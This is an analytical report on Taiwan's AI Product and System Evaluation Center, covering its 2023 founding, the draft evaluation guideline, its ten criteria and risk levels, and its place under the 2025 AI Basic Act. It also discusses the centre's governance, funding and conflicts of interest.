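# Taiwan's AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC): founding and mandate

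## How Taiwan decided to set up an AI evaluation centre

The AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC) is a Taiwanese government body that tests AI products and is building a national system for evaluating them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs launched it on 6 December 2023. It started with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write, summarise, translate and answer questions.

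The ministry says the centre's goal is trustworthy AI, meaning AI that meets stated criteria such as safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy. The term is vague until someone writes down the criteria and measures products against them, which is roughly the job the government gave the centre.

### The government bodies

The Executive Yuan, headed by the premier, is the executive branch of Taiwan's government. It oversees the ministries, and its weekly meeting functions as a cabinet.

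The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) opened in August 2022 and covers telecommunications, information, cybersecurity, the internet and broadcasting. Audrey Tang was its minister throughout 2023. The ministry's Administration for Digital Industries (ADI) deals with software firms and similar companies and is responsible for the evaluation centre. The ministry also supervises the National Institute of Cyber Security (NICS), a research institute that Tang chaired.

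A different ministerial-level body, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), is responsible for research policy. Wu Tsung-tsong headed it in 2023 and was also a minister without portfolio in the Executive Yuan. Both titles appear on the slides for *布局臺灣、展望世界 扎根未來科技創新* (Wu, 2024), a talk to university presidents.

Early in 2023 the NSTC was the more visible of the two on AI. In March it opened the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence, which is easy to confuse with the AIEC but seeks research partners abroad and helps agencies coordinate the rules they are writing. According to PDIS's *Taiwan's government officially opens AI Center of Excellence*, Wu said at the opening that the NSTC was drafting ethical and general principles for AI. Such principles don't settle who checks a given product or how.

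### Two action plans

The Executive Yuan put forward its first Taiwan AI Action Plan in 2017, to run from 2018 to 2021. *Human-centered AI*, a slide deck by Robin Bing-Yu Chen, a deputy minister at the NSTC, lists the plan's five strands: developing talent, fostering a lead role for Taiwan in AI, making the island an innovation hub, liberalising laws and opening test grounds, and transforming industry with AI. None of them was about checking whether a product was safe or fair. The strand closest to regulation was meant to loosen rules so that companies could try things out.

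By the government's own count the plan did well. The Executive Yuan's Office of Science and Technology Policy credited it with NT$40 billion in funding and 33,000 people trained, and said that it had contributed to 48.7 percent of companies deploying AI, figures that appear in AI Taiwan's *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan*, a Taipei Times report of June 2023 on a government website. (How many of those companies would have adopted AI anyway is another matter.)

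The plan had not dealt with the problems that came with adoption. In a background paper on AI policy, the Ministry of Digital Affairs lists privacy leaks, bias and discrimination, misjudgement and forgery, and fraud, and adds that companies had begun to care about whether AI was safe and robust. It presents these risks and international competition as the context for the second plan.

The Executive Yuan approved that plan, the Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0 (2023-2026), in February 2023 by the ministry's dating, although the Taipei Times was still calling it new in June. Its vision has three parts: to upgrade industry with AI, to improve social welfare with AI, and to make Taiwan a rising AI power. The money side is ambitious too, with a target of more than NT$250 billion (about US$8 billion) for the value of the AI industry. The work falls under five headings:

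- improving and enlarging the pool of talent
- deepening technology and developing industry
- improving the operating environment
- raising Taiwan's international influence
- responding to questions about people and society

The centre comes under the third heading. ADI quotes the task from the plan in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), a draft guideline on evaluating AI products and systems. The one-line task is to set up an AI product and system evaluation centre and promote AI rules and standards that connect with international ones. The "operating environment" in the heading means the conditions under which companies make and sell AI, but the Taipei Times translated the heading as "enhancing work environments", so readers who rely on the English press could easily miss the task.

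In the same guideline, ADI reviews what others had already published: the OECD's recommendation on AI (2019), American guidance for regulators (2020), the EU's draft AI Act (2021) and the risk management framework of the US standards institute, NIST (2023). Taiwan's firms sell abroad, so a purely local test would be of limited use to them. ADI's domestic reason for testing is that biased algorithms, self-driving car crashes and hackers who defeat a bank's face recognition make the public wary of AI, which makes companies slower to invest. On this account, testing is meant to encourage the use of AI at least as much as to restrain it.

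The Office of Science and Technology Policy presented the plan in early June 2023. It said that the Ministry of Digital Affairs would establish the centre, and that the centre and a set of draft laws would together give AI use a legislative basis. It is unclear how a testing centre would help provide a legislative basis, but the Office may have meant that AI laws need a body that can measure compliance. The Executive Yuan promised a draft basic act on AI, a general law setting principles for the whole field, for that September.

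The September date was far too optimistic. According to a later release from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the NSTC began to plan the act only in 2024 and announced a draft on 15 July of that year. The ministry took over the bill in 2025, and the legislature passed it on 23 December 2025. The centre had opened two years before the law meant to accompany it was passed.

### Rules for civil servants, and a Taiwanese language model

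The Executive Yuan did regulate its own staff's use of AI in 2023. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and officials were using it. On 18 July, the NSTC released draft guidelines for government workers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The draft banned the use of AI on sensitive or classified material (Pan, 2023, *NSTC releases draft AI rules for government staff*). The public had ten days to comment (Focus Taiwan, 2023, *Consultation on public sector generative AI use open until July 28*).

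The cabinet approved the guidelines on 31 August. According to PDIS's *Cabinet approves draft guidelines for use of generative AI by Executive Yuan*, Premier Chen Chien-jen spoke at that meeting about risks to individuals, society and national security, and asked the Ministry of Digital Affairs to take the lead on standards and training. The NSTC had written the rules of conduct, and the technical follow-up went to the ministry already due to open a testing centre.

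The NSTC was also building its own language model, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), which it announced in February 2023. It showed the first results in June. The Taipei Times reported that the model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a budget of NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion (US$65 million to US$98 million). That was small by international standards, as Wu admitted. The developers planned a 13-billion-parameter trial version once more processors came online in October, and a commercial version by the end of the year.

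The case for TAIDE was mostly cultural. Wu wanted a system that reflected Taiwan's phrases, Mandarin usage and values, and the team planned to feed it documents in traditional Chinese characters as well as material in Hoklo (commonly known as Taiwanese) and Hakka. In a talk on the Ministry of Digital Affairs site, Tang also described two all-day workshops at which citizens worked on a "collective constitution" for the model, a set of principles for how it should behave.

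TAIDE gave the government a model to test and a reason to test. It also put the state in the awkward position of being both developer and examiner. Tang's answer was that the science minister's team trained the model, while Tang's side evaluated it through "an independent setup" that also covered Meta's Llama and other openly released models. The ministries were independent of each other, but both ministers answered to the same premier. This makes the arrangement a weaker safeguard than an outside examiner would be, though much better than letting the developers evaluate their own model.

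### From June to October 2023

Tang first spoke about the centre at an international event on 15 June 2023, on an AI Summit London panel with Laurence Moroney of Google about how to regulate fast-moving technology. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang attends London Tech Week AI Summit and Roundtable Meeting* (2023) reports that Tang expected NICS to establish an "AI Evaluation Center" by the end of the year and to work closely with TAIDE. Together they would promote openly licensed language models that could adapt to the languages of different ethnic groups.

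In September the deputy minister, Lee Huai-jen, gave a slightly later deadline. The Taipei Times reported Lee saying that the ministry would set up an evaluation system and a centre by the end of 2023 or early in 2024. Lee was speaking at DevDays Asia, a technology forum that Microsoft organises with ADI. Lee did not mention NICS in the reported remarks.

Later that month the ministry returned to the end of 2023 as its target for opening the centre, this time in a written report to the legislature. In the report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2023), which covered its work as a whole, it argued that the growth of generative AI made it necessary to confirm that outputs were accurate, reliable and safe. It therefore planned to open a centre, join international organisations and develop rules and standards in line with theirs. The centre's name was then longer, roughly "AI System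 and Product Evaluation and Verification Centre". By December the name no longer included the word for verification, which in this context means certification.

According to the report, the ministry also received Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, in September and discussed AI system evaluation and several cybersecurity topics with her. Tang travelled to the United States that month and met Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, to discuss how the two sides might cooperate on evaluation. Meta later attended the centre's launch.

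Tang wanted the centre to do more than test products. At the end of October, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Mario Fritz*, Tang told Fritz, a researcher who coordinates a European network on safe AI, that traditional cybersecurity had to expand to cover attacks on people's judgement, such as those using cloned voices or persuasive chatbots. Tang wanted ways to notice and measure the effects of such attacks on society. Tang linked this work to NIST, whose remit was growing under a new US executive order, and presented the AI Evaluation Center as Taiwan's side of a partnership between institutes. In another conversation before the launch, Tang promised "a strong social eval component" from the following year.

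### The launch

The ministry launched the centre on 6 December 2023 at National Taipei University of Technology (Taipei Tech). Tang and Wu attended, along with representatives of other Executive Yuan agencies, industry associations and the language-model developers TAIDE, Meta and Microsoft. Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023) lists the guests in English, with some names garbled. Its "Cheng-Chung Wu" is Wu Tsung-tsong, and its "National Center for Cyber Security Technology" is NICS. The year it gives as "113", from Taiwan's official calendar, is 2024.

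The text reads like a ministry announcement and gives the ministry's account of its own plans. The ministry had already drawn up test items for language models, under ten criteria it took from international standards, and had started preliminary tests with NICS and the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government-backed institute for applied research.

For 2024, the ministry planned to establish testing laboratories, which test a developer's product on request and report the result, and certification bodies, which judge from written test evidence whether the product meets the criteria. That year the centre would also continue testing language models, and the ministry would invite other agencies to help test the kinds of AI in their own fields. The centre was also to write an evaluation system and guidelines, and to develop testing tools for different categories of product,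 but neither task had a firm date.

The ministry could publish the promised guideline by itself, and ADI had released a draft by March 2024. A working market of laboratories and certification bodies was much harder to create, because companies would have to want to pay for tests or be required to by law, and Taiwan had no such law in December 2023.

### The change of host

In June Tang had named NICS as the body that would set up the centre. But ADI, an agency for industry, issued the draft guideline in March 2024, and the cover lists ITRI and NICS as the bodies that carried out the work. NICS had gone from host to one of two partners under ADI. Neither the ministry's September report nor the guideline gives a reason for the change, and the ministry does not appear to have explained it publicly elsewhere.

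The September report suggests that the ministry already treated the centre as industrial policy three months before it opened. The ministry placed it in the chapter on industry, under a heading about bringing AI into companies and turning AI into a business, between items on expected sales and help for AI firms. The centre does not appear in the chapter on cybersecurity research, which is the kind of work NICS does.

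That does not settle the matter, because Tang was still linking the centre to NICS in the conversation with Fritz at the end of October. In the other conversation before the launch, Tang says that "my institute, the Cybersecurity Institute" will set it up. Either the decision came very late or, as seems more likely, there was never a full handover. Tang ran the ministry and chaired the institute, so "my institute" may have been shorthand for a project that both shared, and NICS did continue to do part of the work.

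The centre's purpose may also have influenced where it was placed, although this is a guess. A body that studies what chatbots do to society fits reasonably well in a security institute, but one that tests products so that local firms can sell them abroad fits better under ADI. The launch announcement is mostly about such testing and doesn't mention the social evaluation that Tang had promised a few weeks earlier. The Ministry of Digital Affairs continued to consult citizens about AI, but in a later release it lists those public deliberations as a separate measure from the centre.

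## What the centre is asked to do, and with what authority

### The mission

At the launch, the ministry promised a fair and reliable way to evaluate AI products and systems. According to Taipei Tech's account, the centre is to write the evaluation system and guideline and offer tests to Taiwanese developers, using tools that borrow from foreign methods but suit local needs. The ministry also wants it to help compliant products enter foreign markets.

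The ministry's safety aims were to limit the harm that AI products might do and to make sure that people use the technology correctly. Its industrial aims were more efficient domestic products, alignment with international standards and faster expansion abroad. Both sets of aims call for rigorous testing, since a foreign buyer has little use for a test that every product passes. But they conflict when a product does badly, because a safety body would want to warn the public, while an export programme would rather help the firm fix the fault quietly and try again. The ministry does not appear to have said which should come first.

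Later wording focuses more on industry. On its website, the Ministry of Digital Affairs says the purpose of AI evaluation is to grow the domestic industry and expand its reach in global markets. The ministry lists AI's effects on children's rights, human rights and gender as separate work.

The centre can't open foreign markets by itself, because buyers and regulators abroad decide whose tests they accept. The Ministry of Digital Affairs told the legislature in April 2026 that it was working with LNE, a French testing body, and planned a trial in Taiwan of an AI certification scheme from the American company UL Solutions.

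### The draft guideline of March 2024

The draft guideline that the Ministry of Digital Affairs issued through ADI is voluntary and offers pointers and suggestions, as ADI states in the section on scope. Three months earlier, the ministry had also promised rules that AI products in Taiwan "should adhere to", which sounds much more like a duty.

It covers developers in five industries: information, telecommunications, communications media, cybersecurity and the internet. These are the industries that the ministry itself oversees. Banks, hospitals and carmakers answer to other regulators, so the guideline leaves them out, even though ADI opens with a hacked bank and a self-driving car crash as reasons for testing. A software firm that sells to a hospital is in scope. A hospital that writes its own software seems not to be. (In its conclusion ADI also addresses government bodies at every level,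 which it had not listed in the scope.)

ADI defines evaluation as testing and assessing an AI product. Accreditation is formal recognition that a person or organisation is competent at a given task, for instance that a laboratory can run the tests. A certification body judges written evidence, which can come from an accredited laboratory or, under ADI's definition, from the developer. A certificate could therefore rest on the developer's evidence alone, unless the certification body requires more.

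The guideline gives the centre one power, to amend the guideline by public notice, which the ministry and ADI can also do. The centre can't make anyone follow the guideline.

More than a third of the document is management advice. ADI suggests that companies estimate a risk as roughly its impact times its likelihood, decide how much risk they will tolerate, and switch off any system that exceeds the limit. It also recommends that they keep the people who build a system separate from those who test it, protect whistleblowers, and offer redress to people the system harms. The advice is reasonable, but a company could follow all of it without sending a product to the centre.

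### The ten criteria

ADI asks evaluators to judge a product on ten criteria, which it defines roughly as follows:

- safety: a fault in the product does not harm people, property or the environment
- explainability: people can trace how an input led to an output, and why
- resilience: the product adapts to different environments, needs and conditions
- fairness: it treats groups and individuals equally, whatever their race, sex, politics or disability
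- accuracy: its outputs come close to the true results
- transparency: users know enough about its purpose, training data and design to avoid relying on false assumptions
- accountability: its developers answer for what it does, and can trace and explain its decisions
- reliability: it keeps performing well under noise, interference and abnormal conditions
- privacy: its developers grade and control the risk of exposing facts about a person, such as health or credit
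- security: it withstands attacks, unauthorised access and misuse

At a 2024 meeting with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Tang described the test items as a union of material from the international standards body ISO, NIST, the EU and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE (Ministry of Digital Affairs, transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*). Max Chen of Meta asked whether Taiwan would set its own standards or work with other countries. Tang replied that accuracy was the only criterion missing from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and so was "somewhat domestic".

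NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, several of them compound: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair with harmful bias managed. Nine of ADI's criteria appear in this list, but accuracy does not. NIST instead discusses accuracy under "valid and reliable", using an ISO definition (closeness to the true value) that is nearly the same as ADI's. The domestic part is how ADI tests accuracy. Its first accuracy test checks whether a model uses Taiwanese vocabulary, not whether it gets facts right.

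NIST and ADI also mean different things by "resilience". For NIST, a resilient system can withstand unexpected events. ADI's Chinese term usually means flexibility, and ADI defines it in terms of adjusting and expanding to meet new needs. ADI puts the ability to cope with disturbance under reliability instead. A foreign reader who saw only the English names would probably assume a closer match than there is.

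Soon after the launch, Tang suggested that the centre tested for the broadest range of AI risks of any such centre in the world, and listed all ten criteria. This may have been a fair description of the plan, but it was premature to say the centre already tested so broadly, because the tests ADI set out in March 2024 covered only accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness. ADI acknowledged that the first version of its tool handled only what it could automate for large language models.

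The emphasis has since changed. Taiwan News reported in 2026 that Lin Yi-ching, by then the digital minister, said the centre assessed language models on their comprehension of traditional Chinese, their understanding of Taiwanese society and their alignment with Taiwan's values. The first is fairly close to ADI's accuracy test, but none of the ten criteria obviously covers the other two.

### The four risk levels

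How much testing a product needs depends on its risk level. The Ministry of Digital Affairs took the four levels, and most of the examples, from the EU's draft AI Act.

| Risk level | Examples | What ADI asks |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | manipulation that causes physical or mental harm; social scoring; mass biometric policing | nobody may use the product |
| High | critical infrastructure; school admissions; recruitment; credit scoring; lie detection; visa processing | evaluation, depending on the field |
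| Limited | chatbots; emotion recognition; deepfakes | the company decides whether to evaluate, and warns people of possible negative effects before they use the product |
| Low | video games; spam filters; anything not listed above | the company manages the risk itself |

Suppose a software firm in Taipei sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The firm belongs to the information industry, so the guideline covers it. ADI names CV-screening software as an example of high risk, so the tool should go for testing.

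That "should" is weak. In the chapter on risk levels, ADI writes only that high-risk products may undergo evaluation, depending on the field. It goes as far as a recommendation in the chapter on tests, and there only for products built on large language models. If the firm's tool uses older statistical methods, ADI has no test to offer, although such a tool can discriminate just as badly. If it does use a language model, ADI's fairness test would suit it quite well, since the test swaps a trait such as age or pregnancy in a question and checks whether the answer changes. The firm can still decline, and the guideline has no penalty for that. (Taiwan's ordinary laws against discrimination in hiring apply either way.)

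Suppose the same firm sells a chatbot that answers customers' questions. This is a limited-risk product, so the firm decides whether to have it tested, though it should still warn users. If an employer then starts using the chatbot to sort job applications, perhaps without the firm's knowledge, the use is high risk even though the software hasn't changed.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs had worked from an early draft of the EU act, which changed before it came into force in August 2024. For example, ADI's list classes emotion recognition as limited risk, but the final act generally treats it as high risk and mostly bans it in workplaces and schools. A Taiwanese exporter who relied on the guideline would misclassify emotion recognition systems under EU law.

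### Problems with the design, and the case for a voluntary start

The guideline is voluntary and cannot ban anything, although ADI writes that products with unacceptable risk "will be" banned from use. ADI names no one to enforce the ban and no punishment for breaking it, so at best companies learn from it what the government disapproves of. Social scoring and mass biometric policing are also mostly things governments do, and the ministry does not run the police.

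The choice of language models for the first tests also fits badly with the risk levels. The best-known products built on them are chatbots, for which testing is optional. A language model released with no stated use is even harder to place. The low-risk level covers everything that ADI has not listed elsewhere, so on a literal reading such a model would count as low risk, as spam filters do.

The centre had practical reasons to begin with language models. Software can put thousands of questions to a model and mark many of the answers, and ChatGPT had made these models the public's main idea of AI. Testing a credit-scoring or border-control system would have needed data and cooperation from other ministries. But the centre started with what was easy to test, while other products are more dangerous by the guideline's own reasoning.

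The case for a voluntary start is stronger. In Taiwan only a statute can impose new duties on companies, and there was still none on AI testing, so the ministry could not have made the tests compulsory on its own. The tests were also crude, covering half the criteria and one type of product, and compulsory testing at that stage would have passed or failed products on thin evidence. Taiwan also had some experience with a voluntary approach. ADI's short list of references includes a scheme for security self-testing of mobile apps and another for a security mark on connected devices.

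The weakness of any voluntary scheme is that it appeals to companies that expect to do well, while those with dangerous products have a reason to stay away. Such a scheme is therefore a poor way to protect the public, though it is useful for developing tests.

ADI does not appear to have published a final version of the guideline. In a 2024 release the Ministry of Digital Affairs listed "issuing AI assessment guidelines" among its measures, without mentioning that the document was a draft.

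### The AI Basic Act

The government kept working on evaluation tools and risk levels while it prepared the law. In September 2024, a group of ministers without portfolio who coordinate digital legislation asked the Ministry of Digital Affairs to report its progress on both at their next meeting on AI law. This comes from an investigation by the Control Yuan, the branch of government that audits and investigates officials.

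Both tasks then went into the AI Basic Act, though the bill the Executive Yuan approved on 28 August 2025 does not reliably reflect the final text. *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), a summary of the bill by the law firm TIPLO, places the evaluation tools in Article 8 and the risk framework in Article 9. In the enacted text, available on the Ministry of Digital Affairs website, they are in Articles 5 and 16.

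The lead authority also changed. The bill gave the role to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, according to PPC Land's *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps*. The legislature gave it to the NSTC, as Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reported on the day of the vote. The ministry that runs the centre therefore has specific tasks under the law but is not its lead authority.

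The enacted Act also has no equivalent of the bill's Article 10, a change that may matter more to the centre. According to TIPLO's summary, that article would have let the government set up standards, verification, traceability or accountability mechanisms through laws or guidelines. It would have been a natural legal basis for a certification scheme.

The Act took effect on 14 January 2026, the day the president promulgated it. Article 5 requires the ministry and other agencies to provide or recommend evaluation and verification tools or methods to sector regulators, the ministries and commissions that each oversee an industry. The tools are meant to help with two matters the article also covers: the best interests of children, and high-risk products, which must carry notices or warnings. Those who develop the tools must consult industry, scholars, civil society groups and legal experts.

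The Act's 20 articles don't mention the centre or give it power to demand a product for testing, inspect a company or fine anyone. The duty to provide evaluation tools falls on the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which could in principle meet it through another body. *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, the ministry's web page on the law, lists evaluation tools among the ministry's own tasks.

In practice, the Ministry of Digital Affairs is using the centre. The ministry wrote in its April 2026 report that, in response to the Act, the centre can give other ministries advice, technical support and evaluation services. It planned to work with them on tools for areas such as children, gender equality and human rights. This makes the centre a consultant to regulators, a more useful role than it had in 2024, but it still depends on regulators asking for its help.

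Companies have few new duties so far. Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) concludes that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector. This is broadly right, except that once a sector regulator has consulted the ministry and found a product to be high risk, a company will in most cases have to add the notices or warnings that Article 5 requires.

### The risk framework of July 2026

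Article 16 requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to produce a risk classification framework in line with international standards, and sector regulators to base their own rules on it. The ministry sent a draft to the Executive Yuan in March 2026, according to its *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, and published version 1.0 on 7 July. The lawyers Tseng and Cheng (2026) describe the framework as mainly a common guideline and standard for those regulators in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*.

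Instead of using the four levels, the Ministry of Digital Affairs now asks each regulator to list the AI uses in its industry, check them against 20 types of risk, judge how serious the harm could be, and decide on a response. A use is high risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. Regulators must judge this as if existing safeguards were absent. They may answer "hard to tell", but should then keep monitoring the use.

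Under the framework, the regulator responsible for employment would set the risk level of the CV-screening tool, which the firm would no longer work out for itself from a list. The ministry gives systematic unequal treatment in recruitment as an example of serious harm to basic rights. If the regulator found the tool to be high risk, it would have to require warnings, settle who is liable when the tool causes harm, and set up a system of redress, compensation or insurance. Chatbots are also no longer limited risk by default. A regulator could find some of them to be high risk, because the ministry's examples of serious harm include AI that encourages self-harm or spreads illegal medical advice.

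Bans have a stronger but narrower basis than in the 2024 guideline. A regulator should restrict or forbid a use when it threatens the kinds of harm listed in Article 5 and no available technical means can control the risk. It must do so under its own laws, and where those laws don't cover the use, new ones are needed.

The ministry is clearly wary of overregulating. It puts support and guidance first, warns regulators that too much regulation could hold back innovation, and asks them to consider the downsides of not adopting AI as well as the risks of adopting it.

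The framework does not mention the centre, but it allows a regulator to require a risk assessment and audit by an approved third party before a product goes into use. If a regulator did this and named the centre, or a laboratory that uses its tests, as the third party, testing would become compulsory for that industry. Article 18 gives government bodies until January 2028 to bring their laws and administrative measures into line with the Act.

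## Who runs the centre and who does its work

### Two committees and a website

The Ministry of Digital Affairs defines the centre in its March 2024 guideline as two groups. A committee, which Tang called the steering committee, sets policy on AI evaluation and promotes the system. A technical review group helps ensure that the test items are sound and complete. The centre also maintains its own website. The definition includes no director, staff or budget, and the ministry gives no names, number of seats or rules of appointment for either group.

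The centre looks like a programme rather than a legal body, whereas NICS has its own founding statute. ADI's 2024 budget, published under its Chinese name, 數位發展部數位產業署, includes an organisation chart with five policy divisions and four administrative offices, none of which is the centre. Two divisions have related duties, one planning and promoting the AI industry and the other handling software testing, but ADI does not state there which of them looks after the centre.

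### ADI, ITRI and NICS

The guideline doesn't divide the centre's work between ITRI and NICS. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript of the April 2024 meeting with four foreign AI companies, Tang assigns the security criterion to NICS, which already knew how to evaluate cybersecurity.

ITRI's role seems to be wider. In March 2024 ADI sent a five-member delegation to London to discuss AI evaluation. Two members came from ITRI's information and communications laboratories and one from its measurement centre, while none came from NICS. The list is in the trip report by the two ADI officials who led the group, 林 and 鍾 (2024), *赴英國參訪國家量測基準中心（NPL）討論AI評測合作議題及參與「Big Data and AI World 2024」研討會參訪交流報告*. ITRI also helped to organise the public deliberation later that month. One trip would be too little evidence on its own, but together the two facts suggest that ITRI is the general contractor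 and NICS the specialist.

In their trip report, 林 and 鍾 recommend that the technical review group work out detailed test items for other uses of AI, such as image detection and face recognition. Under this plan, the group would decide what to test and the contractors would build the tests.

The two officials were fairly critical of the wider arrangement in Taiwan. In Britain they found the work divided among three institutions. The Alan Turing Institute does research, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) works on standards and measurement, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) gets the standards into use. The officials wanted the ministry to bring in universities or the NSTC's AI Center of Excellence for research, and the economics ministry's standards bureau to provide the link to international standards.

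### The money

ADI's 2024 budget includes NT$67.94 million (roughly US$2 million) for a plan to build an AI evaluation environment and a high-speed computing host. ADI does not name the centre there, but it ties the plan to Action Plan 2.0 and to a mechanism for testing trustworthy AI, which is the centre's work. This is the best available figure for the programme, though it may overstate the cost of testing if part of the money went on the computing host.

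ADI planned to pay the whole sum to contractors, whom it does not name in the budget. About NT$36 million was for their staff, NT$16.8 million for running costs and NT$15.1 million for other items. ADI's own 150 employees cost about NT$1.36 million each that year. At that rate, NT$36 million would pay for about 26 people.

Funding for 2023 and 2025 is harder to trace. In its accounts for 2023, 數位發展部數位產業署 lists each of the year's projects, and none is about AI evaluation, although the ministry had started preliminary tests by that December. The money for those tests may have come from NICS, ITRI or a broader project. In its performance report for 2024 (數位發展部, *113年度施政績效報告*), the ministry said it expected budget cuts to affect its support for AI start-ups in 2025. It mentioned no cut under AI evaluation, so it is unclear whether the centre lost money too.

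### The two tiers

At the April 2024 meeting, Tang called the design a two-tiered system. In the upper tier, an evaluation institution specifies what to test, and a tool laboratory turns those items into software. In the lower tier, testing laboratories run the software on products and report the results. The centre would run a pilot itself, and private laboratories would join from 2025. Timmy Lin presented the centre's plans in much the same terms, and said in other remarks that the centre would help the private sector set up those laboratories.

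The split lets the government add capacity without hiring more testers. If every laboratory uses the same tests, a company also can't choose a laboratory with easier ones, but a mistake in the shared software affects every laboratory's results.

Take the CV-screening tool again, and suppose that it uses a language model and that the whole chain is in place:

1. The evaluation institution specifies a fairness test, and the technical review group checks that the items are complete.
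2. The tool laboratory writes software that puts the questions to a product and marks the answers.
3. An accreditation body examines and approves a private laboratory.
4. The firm applies to that laboratory and gives it a connection to the product. The laboratory selects the test, the risk level and the field of use, and runs the software.
5. The laboratory sends the firm a report.
6. The firm takes the report to a certification body for a decision.

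The guideline is the source for the accreditation and certification steps, because Tang's outline ended with the laboratory's report. A company that commissions software can count as its developer, so an employer who ordered the tool could also apply. In April 2024, the firm's only option at the fourth step would have been the centre's own pilot.

The design was also still changing. Tang expected the centre to specify the evaluation items in the second half of 2024, although ADI had already published a set of tests in March, presumably as a first attempt.

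### Laboratories and accreditation

After the April meeting, the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that it was gradually establishing certification bodies and laboratories. Its performance report for the year describes a service that tests language models and advises their developers, but names no private laboratory, certification body or accreditor in that section. In April 2026 the ministry was planning a trial of UL Solutions' scheme, which suggests that a Taiwanese scheme was not yet well established. It is unclear how many private laboratories had opened by late 2026.

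The guideline doesn't name the accreditor either. An obvious candidate is the Taiwan Accreditation Foundation (TAF), which already accredits laboratories for other kinds of testing. ADI reports in its 2023 accounts that it helped Taiwan's first chip-security laboratory gain TAF accreditation under an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, and that the laboratory had completed compliance tests for two companies. The same route could work for AI, but it would probably be slower, because an accreditor needs an agreed method to check a laboratory against, and methods for testing language models change every few months.

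### The public's part

Tang told the four companies that some of the criteria could be tested more or less automatically, while others needed input from society or review by experts. Public deliberation was supposed to provide the input from society, for example by establishing what people mean by "integrity" before anyone tests for it.

On 25 May 2023, before the centre was founded, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project, whose partners also included OpenAI and Anthropic. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang had launched this non-governmental organisation in 2022 to give the public a say in how AI develops. The ministry joined the project's "Alignment Assemblies", which ask ordinary people what they need from AI and what they fear about it. The workshops behind TAIDE's "constitution" followed that summer.

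ADI ran the larger exercise online on 23 March 2024 with ITRI, National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The government sent text messages to 200,000 people and drew a stratified random sample (one balanced to resemble the population) from those who responded. About 450 people took part, in groups of ten with an automated moderator. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* describes them as "everyday citizens", but Tang counted 120 practitioners among them, more than a quarter.

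Participants discussed whether large online platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision, and how AI could help people spot threats and check information. They concluded that the public should help shape AI rules, and that platforms should identify deceptive content and offer reliable ways to verify what is genuine. These conclusions are sensible but of little help to someone who has to decide whether a language model is transparent or accountable enough.

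The Ministry of Digital Affairs planned to close that gap with a meeting in late April to compare the existing evaluation items with what society expected. The meeting that best fits this plan was held on 17 April, and Tang introduced it as part of the same process. Tang presented the evaluation roadmap there, then asked the companies about labelling AI content, citing sources and suspending accounts that keep posting deceptive material. Tang also proposed new evaluation criteria, but these would measure how well platforms such as Meta's deal with AI deception.

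There is little sign that the deliberation changed the centre's tests. In its performance report, the ministry attributes their design to international norms, expert advice and the procedure Taiwan uses to build question banks for school tests, and does not mention the deliberation. Tang's departure from the ministry in May 2024 may partly explain this. The later aim of checking whether models share Taiwan's values depends on a criterion that a citizens' assembly could help to define.

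### Talks abroad, and one agreement

Tang described the link with NIST as a working relationship with its AI Safety Institute, with visits in both directions and continuing work, but did not mention a signed agreement. At the end of 2024, the ministry still listed NIST only as a body it meant to keep in contact with.

During the British trip, from 4 to 10 March 2024, ADI's deputy head suggested at NPL that the two sides exchange methods and perhaps check each other's tests. The Alan Turing Institute invited the ministry or ITRI to an online workshop in April, and ITRI accepted and invited the Turing Institute to a forum in Taiwan. BSI offered further online meetings. 林 and 鍾 report no signed agreement with any of the three, and propose building trust first by exchanging data sets and tools.

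The ADI delegation also concludes that Taiwan was ahead in the practical testing of language models and that its hosts were interested in Taiwan's data sets. This is ADI's own assessment, and the comparison is too favourable to Taiwan because the delegation's itinerary did not include Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up the previous November specifically to test advanced models.

On 16 October 2024 the centre signed a memorandum of understanding with LNE, the French testing body, according to the ministry's report. The ministry hoped to use the partnership to follow international trends in evaluation standards. The report doesn't include the memorandum's terms, but a memorandum of this kind falls well short of mutual recognition, under which each side would accept the other's test results.

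### Can an industry agency run the tests?

ADI's legal duties include guiding and rewarding innovation in AI. In the 2024 budget, it set aside NT$186 million to help companies build and adopt AI, including NT$61.5 million in grants. That is nearly three times the money for evaluation. If the centre found a serious fault in a product that ADI had paid a company to develop, ADI would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

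ITRI is in a similar position. The same budget gives ITRI and another institute NT$124 million to develop applications that combine 5G networks with AI, so one of the centre's contractors also makes the kind of technology the centre is meant to test. Another problem is that the centre advises developers as well as testing their models, so it could end up judging its own advice.

This conflict is not very alarming while testing is voluntary. Companies are more likely to hand a model to an agency they know and trust, and the arrangement is not unique to Taiwan. In the US, NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. The conflict would matter much more if a regulator used the 2026 risk framework to make a test compulsory, because people would then rely on the result whether or not they trusted ADI.

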